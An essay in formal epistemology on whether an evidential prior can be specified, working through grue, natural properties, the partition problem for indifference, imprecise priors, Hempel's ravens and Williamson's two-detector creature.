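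It is not obvious which option Williamson should take. P is not anybody's credence, so he is not a subjectivist in Titelbaum's sense. But if intrinsic plausibility varies with the inquiry, as his remark about contexts allows, favouring would be relative to something besides evidence and hypotheses. If the context is fixed, he has to claim that people sometimes know one hypothesis to be intrinsically more plausible than another without inferring this from their evidence. The history of "odourless" shows that such judgements can be wrong, but not that they never amount to knowledge. The Copernicans may even help him. If they could assess their evidence correctly while holding a bad list of properties, people can make some comparisons without a correct and complete list. Titelbaum would say that the Copernicans were assessing their evidence relative to their own understanding of the world, and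 the example does not settle which description is right.

### Natural properties and explanatory order

The most popular account of what makes green better than grue uses David Lewis's idea that some properties are more natural than others. In *Naturalness*, Dorr and Hawthorne give the example of negative charge. On Lewis's view, it is a far more natural property than the one that a thing has if it either carries a negative charge or belongs to a spoon. They also report that some philosophers consider this way of talking a serious mistake. Bradley (2020), in *Naturalness as a Constraint on Priors*, proposes giving higher priors to more natural hypotheses.

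This gives the right verdict on the emeralds if green is more natural than grue, but turning that verdict into probabilities is harder. *Indistinguishability as a constraint on priors* (Avni 2024) describes Bradley's method as ranking possible worlds by how simple their descriptions are in a language whose predicates stand for natural properties. The method therefore needs a measure of simplicity, and Avni notes that arguably nobody has found one. So the formal half of Carnap's problem remains even after we use metaphysics to choose the vocabulary.

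Huemer makes a more specific proposal. He keeps the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities we have no reason to rank, but says we should apply it at the level that explains the others. In one of his examples, someone draws a marble that is red, blue or green, then turns a lamp on if the marble is red and off otherwise. The probability that the lamp is on is 1/2 if we give "on" and "off" equal probability, and 1/3 if we give the three colours equal probability. Huemer thinks 1/3 is clearly right, because the marble's colour explains the state of the lamp.

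He then applies this to induction. Suppose a process produces outcome A or outcome B each time, and we know nothing else about it. If the laws of nature give the process some chance c of producing A, that chance explains the sequence of outcomes. So we should spread our probability evenly over the values of c from 0 to 1, not over the sequences. The probability of getting A on each of the first i trials is then the integral of cⁱ from 0 to 1, which is 1/(i + 1), and the probability of getting A on each of the first i + 1 trials is 1/(i + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives the probability of A on the next trial, (i + 1)/(i + 2), which is the rule of succession again. This argument gives a reason for the choice that looked arbitrary in Carnap's system.

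The reason depends on a disputed view of laws. David Lewis and others who follow Hume hold that laws and chances merely summarize what happens. In that case particular events explain the chances, Huemer's rule applies to the sequences, and past observations give no evidence about later ones. Huemer counts this against the Humean view. A Humean could equally count it against the rule, since it seems odd that our expectations about the next emerald should depend on a dispute in metaphysics. A paper with an abstract on PhilArchive claims that neither side is better off, because both can justify induction only with "extremely strong and unmotivated probabilistic biases".

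Huemer also does not claim to have solved Goodman's puzzle, and he sets "grue-like" predicates aside at the outset. He has to, because spreading probability evenly over chances, rather than over sequences, still gives conflicting predictions for different predicates. Suppose that a thousand emeralds examined before 2030 are all green, and that the next is examined in 2030. If we spread our probability evenly over the possible chances of an emerald being *green*, the probability that the next one is green is 1001/1002. If we instead spread it evenly over the possible chances of an emerald being *grue*, the probability that the next one is grue, and therefore blue, is also 1001/1002.

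But Huemer could reply with his claim that if one thing holds in virtue of another, the other comes first in the order of explanation. An emerald examined today is grue in virtue of being green and having been examined in time, and it does not seem to be green in virtue of being grue. So a chance of being green would be more basic than a chance of being grue. This seems right to me, but only as a judgement about colours and emeralds, like Williamson's remark. Someone who spoke the language of "grue" could write the same argument with the words exchanged, and her mistake would not lie in the argument's form.

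### A principle that no formula states

"Prefer natural properties" and "start from what explains the rest" can be principles, not just hunches, even if no formal rule captures them. The principle that cruelty is wrong is general and guides people in new cases, although nobody can pick out cruel acts by the grammar of their descriptions. Induction may be similar. Eagle (2023), in *Probability and Inductive Logic*, contrasts formal consequence, which excludes hypotheses that contradict the evidence but does not rank the others, with inductive reasoning, which depends on content. He quotes the philosopher of science John Norton, who holds that facts about the subject matter license an induction. For Williamson, those facts cannot all be evidence, because P would then have no role, but P can still depend on what hypotheses are about.

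Applying a principle of this kind takes judgement, and the result is usually a ranking. Suppose everyone agrees that "all emeralds are green" is more plausible than any version of "all emeralds are grue". Take the 365 versions whose dates fall on successive days of 2030, and suppose for simplicity that either one of these or "all green" is true. If "all green" is ten times as plausible as each rival, the rivals together are 36.5 times as plausible as "all green", which then has a probability under 3%. If it is ten thousand times as plausible as each rival, its probability is over 96%. The ranking is the same in both cases, so a person who relies on it still has to judge how much more plausible green is.

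## A square of unknown size, with vague priors and missing values

A ranking does give a number when two possibilities are equally plausible and one of them must be true, since each then has probability 1/2. The principle of indifference, which Huemer applies to the chances of an unknown process, extends this to possibilities that we merely have no reason to rank. If the principle worked, it would supply priors where we know least, but we can usually divide up the possibilities in more than one way.

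### One half or one quarter

The philosopher Roger White discusses a square about which we know only that it is at most two feet wide. We have no reason to favour any part of the range of possible widths, and if we spread our probability evenly over that range, the probability that the square is at most one foot wide is 1/2. But its area could be anything up to 4 square feet, and we have no reason to favour any part of that range either. If we spread our probability evenly over the area, the probability that it is at most 1 square foot is 1/4. A square is at most one foot wide exactly when its area is at most one square foot, so the principle of indifference gives the same event two probabilities, which is known as the partition problem.

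Spreading probability evenly over the volume of a cube with the same width gives 1/8. In general, spreading it evenly over the kth power of the width gives 1/2^k. This is about 0.9 for k = 0.15 and about 0.01 for k = 6.64, so we can get any answer between 0 and 1 by choosing the power. Even if we ruled out strange quantities such as the 0.15th power of the width, we would still have both 1/2 and 1/4, because width and area are both ordinary quantities.

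The same problem arises in science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives an example from climate modelling, where "ice residence time in clouds" and "ice fall rate in clouds" describe essentially the same thing and are inversely related. Suppose, with invented figures, that the residence time is between one and four hours. If we spread probability evenly over the time, the probability that it is at most two hours is 1/3. If we instead spread probability evenly over the rate, measured as one divided by the time, the probability that the time is at most two hours is 2/3.

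Harold Jeffreys and E. T. Jaynes looked for distributions that do not depend on such choices. For a quantity like width, the natural candidate spreads probability evenly over the logarithm. The logarithm of the area is twice the logarithm of the width, so an even spread over one is an even spread over the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, the Jeffreys-Jaynes approach gives a consistent answer of 1/2 in its version of the square puzzle. The approach also gives a probability of 1/2 that a square is at most two feet wide if we know only that it is between one and four feet wide.

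But this method fails for White's square, which has no minimum width. The logarithm of the width therefore has no lower limit, and a distribution spread evenly over an infinite range cannot add up to 1. If we add a minimum of one inch, the probability that the square is at most a foot wide is about 0.78. With a minimum of a hundredth of an inch, it is about 0.91. So the answer depends on a minimum that we know nothing about.

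Someone could also defend indifference as a form of caution. Jon Williamson (2018), who is not the Williamson who wrote *Knowledge and Its Limits*, argues in *Justifying the Principle of Indifference* that it minimizes worst-case expected loss. Suppose the penalty for a credence is its squared distance from 1 if the claim is true and from 0 if it is false. A credence of 0.5 that the square is at most one foot wide gets a penalty of 0.25 either way. A credence of 0.25 gets a penalty of only 0.06 if the square is wider, but 0.56 if it isn't. So 0.5 is the safest choice. But if we start from four equal bands of area and add up the penalties for all four, the safest choice is 1/4 for each band. The safest credence therefore depends on which list of possibilities we use, and the puzzle was how to choose that list.

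Jon Williamson also concludes that the argument works better as practical advice than as an argument about accuracy, because the accuracy version conflicts with evidentialism, roughly the view that only evidence should determine credences. But Timothy Williamson's P is supposed to determine how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and a good practical reason to act as if the probability were 1/2 would not show that it is 1/2.

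### White's defence and Smith's reply

White thinks most philosophers are wrong to blame the principle of indifference for the contradiction. He sets probabilities aside and considers only when two propositions are on a par, meaning that we have no more reason to believe one than the other.

Let N be the proposition that the square is narrow (at most one foot wide), and W the proposition that it is wider than that. Let A1 to A4 be the propositions that the area falls in the first, second, third or fourth square foot of the range. It seems that N and W are on a par, and that A1 to A4 are all on a par with each other. But N is equivalent to A1, and W is equivalent to "A2 or A3 or A4". So we can reason as follows:

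- A2 is on a par with A1, which is equivalent to N.
- N is on a par with W, which is equivalent to "A2 or A3 or A4".
- So A2 is on a par with "A2 or A3 or A4".

That is absurd, because we obviously have more reason to believe that the area is somewhere in three bands than that it is in one particular band of the three. Yet the argument reaches this result without the principle of indifference. It uses only our judgements about what is on a par, plus two assumptions: equivalent propositions are on a par, and if p is on a par with q and q with r, then p is on a par with r. White concludes that at least one of our judgements about the square was mistaken, and that the absurd result is no evidence against the principle.

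If he is right, the principle is true but hard to use. Under it, N and W should get equal probability if they are on a par, but we couldn't tell whether they are, so it would give us no value for N.

One objection to White targets the second assumption. Suppose you saw a getaway car, and someone shows you a long series of colour samples running from red to blue, with neighbours so similar that you can't tell them apart. You have no more reason to think the car matched any one sample than to think it matched the sample next to it. But you may have much more reason to think it was red than blue. So being on a par does not always carry over from one end of a chain to the other. This is a good counterexample to the general assumption, but it needs a long chain of tiny differences, and White's argument about the square has only a few steps.

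Martin Smith has a better reply. Suppose an urn holds marbles of many colours, in proportions we know nothing about. We have no more reason to expect a black marble than a white one. We also seem to have no more reason to expect black than white-7, one precise shade of white, or the other way round. If this meant that the evidence supported black and white equally, and black and white-7 equally, it would have to support white and white-7 equally too. But it supports white more, since every white-7 marble is white and not every white marble is white-7. Smith's diagnosis is that black is *incomparable* with white and with white-7, meaning that neither proposition in each pair has more support than the other, and they don't have equal support either.

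Smith admits that you could resist this argument for incomparability by insisting that black has more support than white-7 because it covers a larger region of the space of colours. He replies that we have no reason to think whoever filled the urn considered the space of colours. That seems right to me, and the square is similar, since nothing we know suggests that its factory spread its products evenly over widths or over areas.

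If some propositions are incomparable, "on a par" is ambiguous. It may mean only that neither proposition has more support. White's chain can then break in the middle, because incomparability does not carry over from one pair to the next, and the principle of indifference is again to blame for the contradiction. Or it may mean that both have exactly equal support. The chain then holds, but we can't conclude that N and W are on a par just because we can't think of a reason to favour either. Smith sees a fundamental tension between indifference and incomparability. *Impermissive Bayesianism*, a paper on whether evidence ever permits more than one rational response, also argues that White's defence fails.

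Eva (2019), in *Principles of Indifference*, tries to save part of the principle by restating it in terms of which propositions a person is more confident in. Of the two versions he considers, one recommends patently irrational states of mind, and the other requires giving up a standard assumption about comparisons of confidence. Even the version he prefers only compares confidence, so it would not give numerical probabilities for the size of the square.

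### Hidden values, indeterminate values and missing values

The square example does not refute Timothy Williamson's view, because he never defines his prior, P, by a principle of indifference. P might assign a probability of 0.4 to the square being at most a foot wide. But it is hard to see what would make 0.4 right and 0.41 wrong. Someone who thinks the prior is not that exact could mean several things.

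She might mean that our description of the prior is rough but the prior itself is exact. "The house near the church" is a rough description, but if only one house is nearby, that house has an exact floor area. The square would then have an exact prior probability, though perhaps nobody could discover it. Alternatively, she might mean that the description fits several distributions equally well and nothing settles which one is meant, as if there were four houses near the church. We could still assert whatever is true of all the candidates. For instance, if every candidate gives N a value between 0.25 and 0.5, then N is not more probable than W, even though N has no single correct value. Or she might mean that the distribution assigns N no value, not even a range.

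Williamson's text supports the view that values are exact. P assigns a real number to every proposition, and he describes only "the characterization of the prior distribution" as "blatantly vague" (p. 212). Exact values would also fit his theory of vagueness, on which a word like "bald" has an exact boundary that nobody can know, though he does not appeal to that theory at this point.

So a prior with missing values, or partial prior, departs from Williamson. He defends values for propositions that nobody has considered on the grounds that P is not anybody's credence. This defence does not help with the square, because we have considered the proposition and still can't find anything that would make one value correct.

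The idea goes back to Keynes, who held in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) that only some probabilities have numerical values and that some cannot even be compared. In his example, someone sets out for a walk when the barometer is high but the clouds are black. Keynes thought rain need not be more likely than not, less likely than not, or exactly as likely as not. He thought the degree to which evidence entails a conclusion sometimes has no place on a numerical scale, however good a person's judgement.

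Peden (2018), in *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"*, describes a poker case from Brian Weatherson in which learning more may leave us without a precise probability. Of the 2,598,960 possible five-card hands, 40 are straight flushes. If all you know is that Lydia has a hand from an ordinary deck, the probability that she has a straight flush is 40/2,598,960, or about 1 in 65,000. Then you notice her expression and tone of voice, and you remember how she has bluffed before. This evidence is all relevant, but on Keynes's theory it may now be impossible to give a precise probability that she has a straight flush.

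If the prior has no value for some propositions, Williamson's definition of conditional probability also fails in cases where the answer is obvious. Let N be the proposition that the square is at most a foot wide. The probability that a fair die lands six given N is 1/6, because the square has nothing to do with the die. But Williamson defines P(six | N) as P(six and N) divided by P(N), and that ratio does not exist if P(N) does not. Someone who wants a partial prior therefore has to treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them by division. Keynes did this, since for him every probability was relative to some evidence. Williamson could do the same, but he would have to change a definition that the rest of his chapter relies on.

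### Using a set of priors

A more popular way to avoid exact values is to use several exact distributions at once. An imprecise prior is a set of probability distributions that each obey the ordinary axioms. Its defenders often compare the set to a committee whose members all have definite opinions. Each member conditionalizes separately on new evidence. A probability is settled if all the members agree on it; otherwise there is only a range. The die is easy to handle because every member gives 1/6 to a six, whatever its opinion about the square.

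Most philosophers who use such sets use them to represent a person's credences, but a set can equally represent several candidates for P. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes some things that a set might represent. The information that a coin's bias towards heads is "about 2/3" is vague but specific, while the information that it is definitely between 2/3 and 1 is unspecific but not vague. Someone may also have a definite credence that she can't discover by introspection. A set of distributions can model any of these, so a reader can't tell from a range alone whether the writer thinks it contains the right number or thinks there is no right number.

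Sets of distributions are attractive because a single number doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it. If you use one exact distribution, heads may well have probability 1/2 both for a coin you know to be fair and for a coin of unknown bias. A set can give exactly 1/2 for the fair coin and the whole range from 0 to 1 for the other. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, similarly complains that indifference principles usually confuse risk, where we know the odds, with uncertainty, where we don't.

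A defender of exact values can reply that an exact distribution does register the difference between the coins, in how it responds to evidence. Suppose we toss each coin once and both land heads. The probability of heads on the next toss is still 1/2 for the fair coin, but it rises to 2/3 for the other coin if we spread our prior evenly over the possible biases. The probability changes more for the coin we have less evidence about. But this reply doesn't justify the even spread over biases, which is another use of the principle of indifference.

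Keynes used "weight" to mean the amount of relevant evidence behind a probability, and assumed that it always grows as we learn more. Peden disagrees, and proposes a measure adapted from Henry Kyburg, whose "Evidential Probability" is a different theory from Williamson's. On this measure, the weight is 1 minus the width of the probability range. Suppose someone is about to draw a ticket from an urn that holds 90 red tickets and 10 blue ones. The probability of blue is 0.1 and the weight is 1. Then you learn that she will draw from the top of the urn, where the proportion of blue tickets is somewhere between 0.2 and 1. The probability is now a range from 0.2 to 1 and the weight has fallen to 0.2, although you know more. The measure has known problems. For example, two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other may leave you with a wide range despite a good deal of evidence. But the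 urn seems like a clear case in which learning something relevant should widen the range.

### The painted coin

White has a case where this looks much less reasonable. Take a proposition X about which you know nothing, such as "the square is at most one foot wide". White knows whether X is true. He paints over a fair coin so that you can't tell which side is heads, then writes whichever of "X" and "not-X" is true on the heads side and the other on the tails side. He tosses the coin, and it lands with "X" facing up. How probable is it that the coin landed heads?

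Before the toss, the probability of heads was exactly 1/2, because the coin is fair. But now the coin shows heads if and only if X is true. Suppose a member of your committee gives X a prior probability of x. For that member, the prior probability that the coin would land heads with "X" showing was x/2, and the prior probability that it would land tails with "X" showing was (1 − x)/2. Dividing the first figure by the total, which is 1/2, gives x, so each member's probability for heads now equals their prior for X. If the committee's values for X covered the whole range from 0 to 1, its values for heads have dilated from the single point 1/2 to that whole range.

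Worse, the same thing happens if "not-X" lands face up. The member's probability for heads is then 1 − x, and these values also cover everything from 0 to 1. So you know in advance that your range for heads will widen from exactly 1/2 to the whole scale, whichever way the coin lands. White objects that if you know what you'll think tomorrow whatever you learn, you should think it today. This is a version of the Reflection Principle, which ties present credences to the credences one expects to have later.

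But each member of the committee does obey the rule. A member who gives X 0.9 will give heads 0.9 if "X" lands up and 0.1 if "not-X" does, and these average to 1/2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the overall range is the same in both cases, but the members have swapped places within it, so the committee is in a different state. The range is therefore not the whole opinion. Titelbaum and Casey Hart have another reply. They argue that you learn "heads if and only if X" here, and that learning this kind of thing has surprising effects even when every probability is exact. For example, an exact distribution that gave X 0.9 would also move heads from 0.5 to 0.9.

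I find this case less troubling for a theory of evidential support than for a theory of credence. After "X" lands face up, the probability of heads should be 1/2 only if X itself has probability 1/2. Someone who is sure that seeing "X" tells her nothing about the coin is therefore applying the principle of indifference to X without noticing. If there is no fact about how plausible X is, it seems right that there is no fact about how strongly the evidence now supports heads, because that support depends entirely on how plausible X is.

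Using a set of probabilities can also make it look sensible to refuse free information. Suppose a ticket costs 40 cents and pays $1 if the coin lands heads. Before looking at the coin, you should buy the ticket. After looking, some members of the committee would pay 90 cents for it and others 10, so it isn't obvious what you should do. Someone with exact probabilities who maximizes expected value should never need to refuse free information. Some defenders of sets think they can preserve part of that result, but as far as I can tell they can't preserve all of it.

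### Ranges that evidence cannot narrow

Dilation happens in rather contrived situations, but the other problem, belief inertia, can affect any hypothesis. Suppose we know nothing about how plausible a hypothesis h is, so we include a prior for every value between 0 and 1. Then we get evidence that is a thousand times more likely if h is true than if it is false. Updating multiplies each prior's odds on h by a thousand, but the resulting probabilities still cover every value between 0 and 1.

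It has not. Choose any value you like, such as 0.01. Some member ends up there, namely the one whose prior odds were a thousandth of 1 to 99. That is a prior of about 0.00001, and the set included it. The same reasoning works for every other value and for every finite likelihood ratio. All the members have moved up, but members from lower down have filled the places they left. Leaving out 0 and 1 themselves does not help, so it isn't enough for every prior in the set to be regular, since a regular prior can still be as close to 0 as you like. We need a set whose values stay some fixed distance away from the ends:

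| Range of priors for h | Range after a likelihood ratio of 10 | Range after a likelihood ratio of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.53 to 0.99 | 0.991 to 0.9999 |
| 0.001 to 0.999 | 0.01 to 0.9999 | 0.50 to 0.999999 |
| Every value between 0 and 1 | Every value between 0 and 1 | Every value between 0 and 1 |

Williamson's exact P does not avoid this problem. If P(h) has one exact value, the evidence raises it to another exact value. But if we know only that the starting value is between 0 and 1, we know only that about the final value too. The inertia is then in our knowledge of P and not in P, so we still don't know how probable h is.

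The statistician Peter Walley was not troubled by inertia. He thought that if you start from complete ignorance, you should expect to stay there, and that sets which are nearly as wide can give reasonable results. For example, a committee can start with every possible probability for the next object's being F and still learn. Suppose that Carnap's λ, his number of imaginary observations, is 2. Carnap assumed that half of these observations were F, but the committee's members need not. Suppose they disagree about the share, with every share between 0 and 1 represented. Before any real observations, their probabilities for the next object's being F range from 0 to 1. If 8 of the first 10 objects are F, the range narrows to between 8/12 and 10/12, or 0.67 to 0.83. If 80 of the first 100 are F, it is 0.78 to 0.80.

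The committee learns because every member has λ = 2. If it also had a member for every larger value of λ, there would always be some whose estimates had hardly moved, and the range would stay at 0 to 1. So the set is wide in one respect, but fixing λ builds in a firm judgement that no member should respond too slowly to evidence.

The philosopher Susanna Rinard goes further and argues that complete ignorance, represented by the whole range from 0 to 1, is never legitimate. This avoids inertia, but we then have to decide which priors to leave out. We could let the evidence decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions proposals to drop priors on which the evidence was extremely improbable, but notes that this would still have to be made precise. Suppose we drop any prior that gave the evidence less than a tenth of the highest probability any prior gave it.

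Suppose ticket 417,223 wins a lottery with a million tickets. Let h be the hypothesis that someone rigged the lottery for that ticket, and suppose the only alternative is that the lottery was fair. If h is true, the result was certain, and if not, it had a probability of one in a million. So members who thought h was likely gave the result a high probability, and the rule expels everyone whose prior for h was below about 0.1. All the remaining members now think h is more than 99.99% probable. We could make up the same kind of hypothesis for any winning ticket. The rule expels the sensible members because it favours any hypothesis tailored to fit the evidence.

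To avoid this, we would have to exclude high priors for h before the draw, and the obvious reason to exclude them is that "rigged for ticket 417,223" is not a very plausible hypothesis. A formal limit on extreme values would not solve the problem either. Suppose every hypothesis must have a prior of at least 0.01. As with the versions of grue, at most a hundred incompatible hypotheses can meet that requirement, and there are a million about which ticket wins. A lower limit would fail in the same way for a larger lottery. So the limit has to differ from one hypothesis to the next, and setting it requires a judgement about those hypotheses.

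Something similar is true of a rule that keeps only priors that we have a positive reason to include. *What determines membership of the representor in the UEV model?*, a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts this with a rule that keeps every prior consistent with the evidence. ("Representor" is another word for the set.) The comment uses an example from the philosopher James Joyce. An urn contains coins with one black side and one grey side, and for every coin with a bias of x towards grey there is another with a bias of 1 − x. Joyce thinks that the probability of a drawn coin landing grey is exactly 1/2, because the possibilities are symmetric. But a distribution that favours the grey-biased coins is also consistent with the evidence, so anyone who agrees with Joyce needs another reason to exclude it. The symmetry is a good reason in the case of the urn, but the square, as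 we saw, has two symmetries that lead to different priors.

Smith considers a set containing only the distributions that are even over the square's width or over its area. This set would give only two values, 0.25 and 0.5, to the proposition that the square is at most a foot wide. He doubts that the restriction is legitimate, since for all we know the factory's squares could have any distribution up to two feet. But if we include every distribution, the range is 0 to 1 and inertia sets in. Choosing a set between these two requires a judgement about which distributions are plausible enough to keep.

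That judgement seems to be the one Williamson's phrase describes, except that it sets a boundary rather than a point, and it is easier to make. You can be confident that a lottery is less likely than not to be rigged for a particular ticket without knowing whether the prior for that is one in ten million or one in a billion. But the boundary will usually be rough as well. If a prior of 0.2 is clearly too high and a prior of 0.02 clearly is not, there may be no exact value in between at which priors become too high. And where the evidence is weak, the answer depends heavily on the boundary. After a likelihood ratio of 10, h is more probable than not on every prior in the committee if the lowest is 0.1, but its probability may be as low as 1% if the lowest is 0.001.

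## Ravens and temperature detectors, and what can be shown without the prior's values

Some questions about evidence have the same answer wherever we draw that boundary. These questions matter to Williamson because he defends his vague notion of plausibility by its results. He thinks we are justified in using P if the resulting theory explains things, and in his handbook chapter he calls this method abductive. He holds that a critic can defeat a theory of evidence only by producing a better one, which explains more or is simpler and stronger, and not just by citing common sense.

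The method sometimes requires us to give up an intuition. On the usual probabilistic definition, e is evidence for h if h is more probable given e than it was without e. Since P(e | e) = 1, anything with a prior below 1 is then evidence for itself, which sounds circular. Williamson accepts this as a limiting case of a simple rule, and remarks that counting 0 as a number also went against common sense. Giving up the intuition is reasonable if the theory gives us enough in return. His own example of a successful Bayesian treatment is a paradox about ravens (p. 212).

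### Black ravens and white shoes

The philosopher Carl Hempel noticed that "all ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven". A white shoe is neither black nor a raven, so it seems to support the second statement, and therefore the first. Yet looking at shoes does not seem to be a way to learn what color ravens are.

The usual Bayesian answer is that a white shoe supports the hypothesis h that all ravens are black, but by a negligible amount. Suppose there are 100 ravens and a million other things that are not black, and that the only rival to h is that 10 of the ravens are not black.

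If someone picks a raven at random, it is black with probability 1 on h and 0.9 on the rival, so the likelihood ratio is 1/0.9, or about 1.11. If she instead picks a non-black thing at random, it is not a raven with probability 1 on h and 1,000,000/1,000,010 on the rival, because on the rival 10 of the non-black things are ravens. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.00001. So a black raven raises the odds on h by about 11%, and a white shoe raises them by about a thousandth of 1%.

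We got these figures without a prior for h. Someone whose prior for h is 0.01 moves to 0.011 after seeing one black raven, and someone whose prior is 0.5 moves to 0.526, but both can agree that the raven was much better evidence than the shoe.

We did use other assumptions, though, and one of them is about the rival. If h is false, there could be 1 non-black raven or 50, and these possibilities give different likelihood ratios:

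| Non-black ravens if h is false | Likelihood ratio from a black raven | Likelihood ratio from a white shoe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.01 | 1.000001 |
| 10 in 100 | 1.11 | 1.00001 |
| 50 in 100 | 2 | 1.00005 |

As before, a single likelihood ratio would be an average over these possibilities, with weights from P. But in every row the raven raises the odds by more than ten thousand times as much as the shoe does, so the same is true of any weighted average, whatever P's weights are.

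Another assumption is about how she picked the things. Suppose she picks at random from everything there is, and gets a white shoe. On either hypothesis there are a million non-black things that are not ravens, so a white shoe was equally probable on both. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the shoe is no evidence for either hypothesis.

We also assumed that the number of ravens does not depend on whether h is true. Suppose the rival is that there are 1,000 ravens, of which 900 are black, and that she again picks from everything. She is then nine times as likely to get a black raven if the rival is true, so a black raven counts against the hypothesis that all ravens are black. We would normally say that this rival has no special plausibility, and that the colour of ravens has little to do with their number. That is probably right, but it is a judgement about P, of the kind Williamson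 means when he says that Bayesian solutions assume "reasonable" priors.

So the treatment of the ravens needs only rough judgements of plausibility. But, as with the emeralds, it cannot favour h over a grue-like rival that fits today's ravens equally well.

### A creature with two temperature detectors

Williamson's most detailed example of what his theory can do is about knowledge with gaps (pp. 230–237). He imagines a simple creature with two detectors. One stores "it is not cold" whenever it is not cold, and the other stores "it is not hot" whenever it is not hot. Neither stores anything false, so we can treat what they store as what the creature knows.

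It can be hot, mild or cold. When it is mild, the creature has both "it is not hot" and "it is not cold", so it knows that it is mild. When it is hot, the creature has only "it is not cold". The creature cannot survey its store and detect that "it is not hot" is missing, so for all the creature knows, it may be hot or mild. A cleverer creature would notice the gap and work out that it must be hot. When it is cold, the creature similarly cannot tell cold from mild.

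Suppose the prior gives each situation 1/3, so "it is hot or cold" starts at 2/3. If it is mild, the creature knows that, and the probability of "hot or cold" falls to 0. If it is hot, the creature's evidence leaves hot and mild, which are equally probable, so the probability of "hot or cold" is 1/2. It is also 1/2 if it is cold. The average of these later probabilities, weighted by the prior, is

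(1/3 × 0) + (2/3 × 1/2) = 1/3.

So the expected later probability is half the prior. We know before any evidence comes in that the probability will fall, whatever the temperature is. This looks like a mistake in the prior, because if the evidence is bound to lower the probability to 1/2 or less, it seems we should lower it now.

In the painted coin case, a range of probabilities was bound to widen, but each exact distribution in the set still had an expected later value equal to its present one. Here, a single exact distribution has an expected later value that differs from its present one.

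We might suspect the equal thirds, but changing them does not help. Call the priors of hot, cold and mild a, b and m, which add up to 1. If it is hot, the later probability of "hot or cold" is a/(a + m). The prior is a + b, and

(a + b)(a + m) = a(a + b + m) + bm = a + bm,

which is greater than a. So a + b is greater than a/(a + m), as long as b and m are above zero. The same argument works if it is cold, and if it is mild the probability drops to 0. The fall is therefore certain on every regular prior, that is, on every prior that gives all three situations some probability. Only its size depends on the values:

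| Prior of hot, cold, mild | Prior of "hot or cold" | Later, if hot | Later, if cold | Expected later probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 0.60, 0.10, 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

In the last row the prior was already low, and the evidence is certain to lower it further. Lowering the prior in advance removes the problem only if "hot or cold" gets a probability of 0. That would rule out hot and cold before looking, which Williamson reasonably calls irrational, since either could be true.

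### When the prior and the expected later probability agree

The trouble comes from what the creature knows in each situation. One situation is *accessible* from another if everything the creature knows in the second is true in the first. Mild is accessible from hot, because when it is hot the creature cannot rule out that it is mild, but hot is not accessible from mild, because when it is mild the creature knows that it is not hot.

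An equivalence relation sorts things into separate groups, as "has the same birthday as" sorts people. If accessibility is an equivalence relation, the creature always knows which group of situations it is in, and nothing more. For accessibility to be an equivalence relation, every situation must be accessible from itself, which always holds because only truths can be known. Accessibility must also run both ways, and if y is accessible from x and z from y, then z must be accessible from x. In the detector case, accessibility does not run both ways.

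Williamson proves that on a finite set of situations, the prior of every proposition equals its expected later probability, for every regular prior, if and only if accessibility is an equivalence relation. To see why, we can consider a single situation x. For each situation from which x is accessible, we divide that situation's prior by the total prior of all the situations accessible from it. The prior of x equals its expected later probability only if these fractions add up to 1.

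If the situations fall into separate groups, each fraction is one member's share of the probability of x's group, so the fractions add up to 1. In the detector case, when x is mild, the fraction for mild is 1 because only mild is accessible from mild. Hot and cold add a/(a + m) and b/(b + m), so the total is above 1 unless a and b are both 0.

Something similar happens whenever x is accessible from w but w is not accessible from x. With a prior that gives nearly everything to w and divides the rest evenly, the fraction for w is almost 1. The fraction for x is well above 0, so the total is too high.

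Now suppose that accessibility is symmetric but not transitive, with y accessible from x and z from y, but z not accessible from x. If we choose a prior that divides nearly all the probability between x and z, each contributes a fraction of almost 1 to the total for y, which is then about 2.

The theorem is useful because economists and decision theorists usually assume that accessibility is an equivalence relation. Williamson argues that it often isn't, and not only for creatures with odd detectors. In his handbook chapter, he describes an animal that gets evidence through several senses and searches its memory for a piece of information. While it waits for a signal that it has found the information, it cannot rule out that the signal will still come. Illusions are another example. Someone who sees a black ball in ordinary light knows that it is black, but someone who sees a red ball that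 looks black in freak lighting may not be able to rule out that she is seeing a black ball in ordinary light.

Because we can choose any prior, the theorem does not require us to know how plausible any temperature is. In *Very Improbable Knowing*, Williamson (2013) explains that he prefers equal weights on a finite set in such models, like the thirds in his example, because readers might otherwise suspect him of rigging the distribution to get the result. He does not claim that equal weights are the only legitimate ones. One sensible prior is enough to show that something can happen, but showing that it must happen requires an argument that covers every sensible prior, as the algebra above does for the detectors.

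### Bets, and inscriptions on a rock

The falling probability can cost the creature money. Suppose a ticket pays £6 if the weather is hot or cold. At a prior of 2/3, the creature values the ticket at £4. After the detectors have operated, it values the ticket at £3 if the weather is hot or cold and at nothing if the weather is mild. A trader who knew this could repeatedly sell the creature tickets for £4 and buy them back for at most £3.

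Williamson has already denied that bets of this kind settle what P is. He adds that when it is hot, the creature cannot know that the probability of "hot or cold" is now 1/2, because it could then infer that the temperature is not mild. So it cannot do the calculation a bettor would need, although its stored information can still cause it to act as if it had.

Someone with exact probabilities should usually welcome free information, but that rule assumes that accessibility is an equivalence relation. Suppose the creature already owns a ticket, and a buyer will offer £3.50 for it later. Without the detectors, it would keep the ticket, which is worth £4. With them, it would sell in all three situations, so it should expect to lose 50p by having them.

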